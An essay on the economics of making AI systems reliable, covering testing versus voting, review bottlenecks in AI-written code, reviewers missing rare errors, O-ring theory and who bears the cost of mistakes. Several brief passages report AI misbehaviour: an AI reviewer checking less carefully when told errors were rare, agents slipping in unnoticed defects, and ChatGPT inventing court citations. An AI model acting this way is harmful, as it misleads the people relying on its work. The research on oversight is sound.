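|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $50 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
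| Testing | $5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Voting | $50 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $46,000 |
| Voting | $5,000 | 1 in a million | $5,000 | $69,000 |

When a mistake costs a hundred times as much, an airline that relies on testing cuts its failure rate only tenfold, so its losses from mistakes rise tenfold. If it instead relies on voting among copies of the system, it cuts its failure rate a hundredfold and its losses don't rise. But voting stays this cheap only while the copies fail independently.

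Budgets rule out a failure rate of zero, because the cost of prevention grows without limit as the failure rate e approaches zero. But the best rate can get as close to zero as anyone likes if the unit cost c keeps falling. A tenfold fall in c cuts the best failure rate tenfold with voting and about threefold with testing. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of voting, but it lowers the cost of testing less if people have to work out the right answers.

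A worker who checks an AI model's drafts faces a similar choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody catches it. To minimize the total time, the worker should check just long enough that about 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake. This takes about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of the model's drafts contain a mistake, and about four minutes if 2% do. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

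That exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find mistakes, and the share of mistakes they miss varies somewhat under other assumptions. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When he told it that mistakes were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment does not show how people would respond.

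### When code is cheaper to write than to review

If AI makes work easy to produce but people still check it, review becomes the bottleneck. Software companies have the best data on this. Programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate of AI's own effect is lower, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected the whole company. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

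| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that the failure rate stayed the same, because a defect that nobody notices leads to no revert and others may take months to cause trouble. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge. The measures also miss defects,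 outages and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues accept.

Code often gets little review outside companies too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Developers who adopted successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Four app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the remaining human work, such as review.

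Their results are only indirect evidence about reliability. Releases may have lagged because careful reviewers held back faulty code, or because much of the extra code was never worth releasing. The researchers could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use. A shortage of reviewers reduces reliability only if it makes review less thorough, rather than just delaying work.

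### Reviewers who miss rare errors

Hiring more reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

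Suppose refund reviewers behaved in the same way. If the agent got half of its decisions wrong, the reviewers would miss mistakes in 3.5% of all decisions. If it got 1% wrong, they would miss mistakes in 0.3%. The better agent makes 50 times fewer mistakes, but only about 12 times fewer get past the reviewers. Improving the agent therefore reduces the mistakes that get through, but by less than it reduces the agent's own error rate.

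People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their judgement changes, not because they become less able to tell targets from other items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people who seldom see a target want more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

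The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. An airline could try something similar by adding deliberately wrong refund decisions to its reviewers' work, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases were no better than having two people read each scan.

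Refund reviewers may be less prone to this effect. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which it appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy, and refund reviewers may seldom learn which mistakes they missed. Their task, comparing a booking with a policy, also differs from searching an image.

Studies of people checking AI agents are more directly relevant, and they also found that people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure, and they were often highly confident while missing them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Still, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns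 that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks, so they may be a poor guide to what reviewers miss at work.

The amount of review an airline must pay for also depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On a million requests, the difference would be 96,000 reviews.

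### The value of the weakest step

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the result. The theory takes its name from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the expected value of the work is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the full value that remains, on average, after someone has done that task.

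Suppose a refund requires finding the right record, making the right decision and paying the right amount. If these steps succeed 99%, 70% and 99% of the time, 69% of refunds are correct. Making the payment step perfect would raise that share by less than one percentage point, while raising the decision step to 99% would add 28 points.

Kremer also showed that improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. Raising the decision step's success rate from 90% to 99% adds 8.8 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other two steps each succeed 99% of the time, but only 5.8 if they each succeed 80% of the time. Firms with skilled workers therefore bid the most for other skilled workers. By the same reasoning, an institution with good records and careful staff has more to gain from a given improvement in AI, so it has more reason to pay for it.

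The theory assumes that several mediocre workers cannot replace a good one. This assumption does not hold when copies of a model fail independently and can vote on an answer. The weakest step therefore matters most where voting does not work, such as finding a missing record.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort in software, with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) of 0.25. In a simple two-input version of their model, where AI output and human effort start out equally important, doubling AI output raises final output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%.

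Automation can also improve the steps that people still do. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who spends the time saved by automating some tasks on the rest. A refund agent could therefore make difficult cases more reliable even if it never handled them, because staff would have longer to think about each one. This did not happen with code review at the company He and colleagues studied. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An airline would get the benefit only if it kept its staff and gave them time to review.

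### Large and small institutions

The cheapest failure rate also depends on an institution's size. Suppose a small airline handles 10,000 refund requests a year and loses $50 on each mistake, so L is $500,000. Testing an agent costs a small airline as much as a large one, so c is still $50 and the cheapest failure rate is 1 in 100. That is ten times the large airline's rate, although each mistake costs both airlines the same. But the small airline pays for votes by the request, so c for voting falls to $50 along with L, and the cheapest failure rate with voting stays at 1 in 10,000.

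Lack of money can also push people towards unreliable tools. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their small firm $5,000 after their brief against the airline Avianca cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The firm's legal research subscription gave it only limited access to federal cases.

But wealthy institutions make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Deloitte could easily have paid someone to check the references. These two cases cannot show which kind of institution fails more often, but they show that money helps only if the institution spends it on checking.

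*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) offers a more systematic comparison, though only in simulation. It considers agencies that run SNAP, the American food assistance programme. AI flags payments that may be wrong, and staff check them. The table shows how many jurisdictions would reach a target error rate.

| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | Staff review only flagged cases | Staff also do ordinary reviews |
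|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

More jurisdictions reach the target with mediocre AI and ordinary reviews than with perfect flagging alone, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error. An agency without enough staff for ordinary reviews could not compensate by buying a better model. Staff skill matters too. If staff corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target with both kinds of review would fall to 24. All these rates are assumptions, and real agencies may do better or worse.

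Hospitals face a similar limit. Having two radiologists read each scan is a well-established safeguard, but a hospital short of radiologists may not be able to provide it.

### Who pays for a mistake

The airline's calculation includes only its own losses. Suppose each wrong decision costs the airline $50 and its customers $450. If the airline counted both, L would be $500 million, and the best failure rate with testing would be about 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 1,000. With voting, it would be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may therefore meet the airline's own standard while leaving a large reliability gap for its customers.

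Liability can shift more of the loss from customers to the airline, as it did when a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer for its chatbot's bad advice. But many people never claim. If only one in ten wronged customers recovered their $450, each mistake would cost the airline an extra $45 on average, and its best failure rate with testing would fall only to about 1 in 1,400. Liability also has little effect on the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt the company, since a company with $10 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion of harm.

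Insurance can pay for such harm, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. If the premium doesn't depend on the failure rate, a mistake costs the insured company almost nothing extra. A premium that rises with the failure rate restores the incentive, but the insurer has to measure that rate, which may take more testing than anyone can afford.

Regulators can set a maximum failure rate or charge for exceeding one. Under a 2025 US law, states with a SNAP payment error rate of at least 6% would have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs, starting in fiscal 2028. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe $50 million at 6% and nothing at 5.9%. This gives it a strong financial reason to get just below 6%, but much less reason to reduce errors further.

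A higher L does not always make a service more reliable. An institution that can't afford either the prevention or the liability may withdraw the service, even if it was doing more good than harm.

### Sharing the cost of reliability

Small institutions can share the cost of reliability. If 100 small airlines shared one refund agent and one set of tests, their combined L would be $50 million, the same as the large airline's. The best failure rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and their total cost of testing and mistakes from $1 million to $100,000. A common standard could have a similar effect by letting a supplier test its product once for all its customers.

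I think this is a strong reply to the claim that small institutions must always accept less reliable AI. It works best when the institutions do nearly the same work. An airline with an unusual refund policy would still need its own tests, and a mistake in the shared agent could affect all 100 airlines at once.

A shared tool improves only the step it performs. If a well-funded benefits office and a poorly funded one both adopt an AI system that makes the right decision 99% of the time, each office still has to find the right records and pay the right amount.

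| | Success at each of the other two steps | Decision step before | Correct payments before | Correct payments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded office | 99% | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Poorly funded office | 80% | 70% | 45% | 63% |

The poorly funded office gains far more from the system, which narrows the gap between the offices from 48 percentage points to 34. The poorly funded office would need better records and more reliable payments to close the remaining gap, and cheaper AI may do little to provide either.
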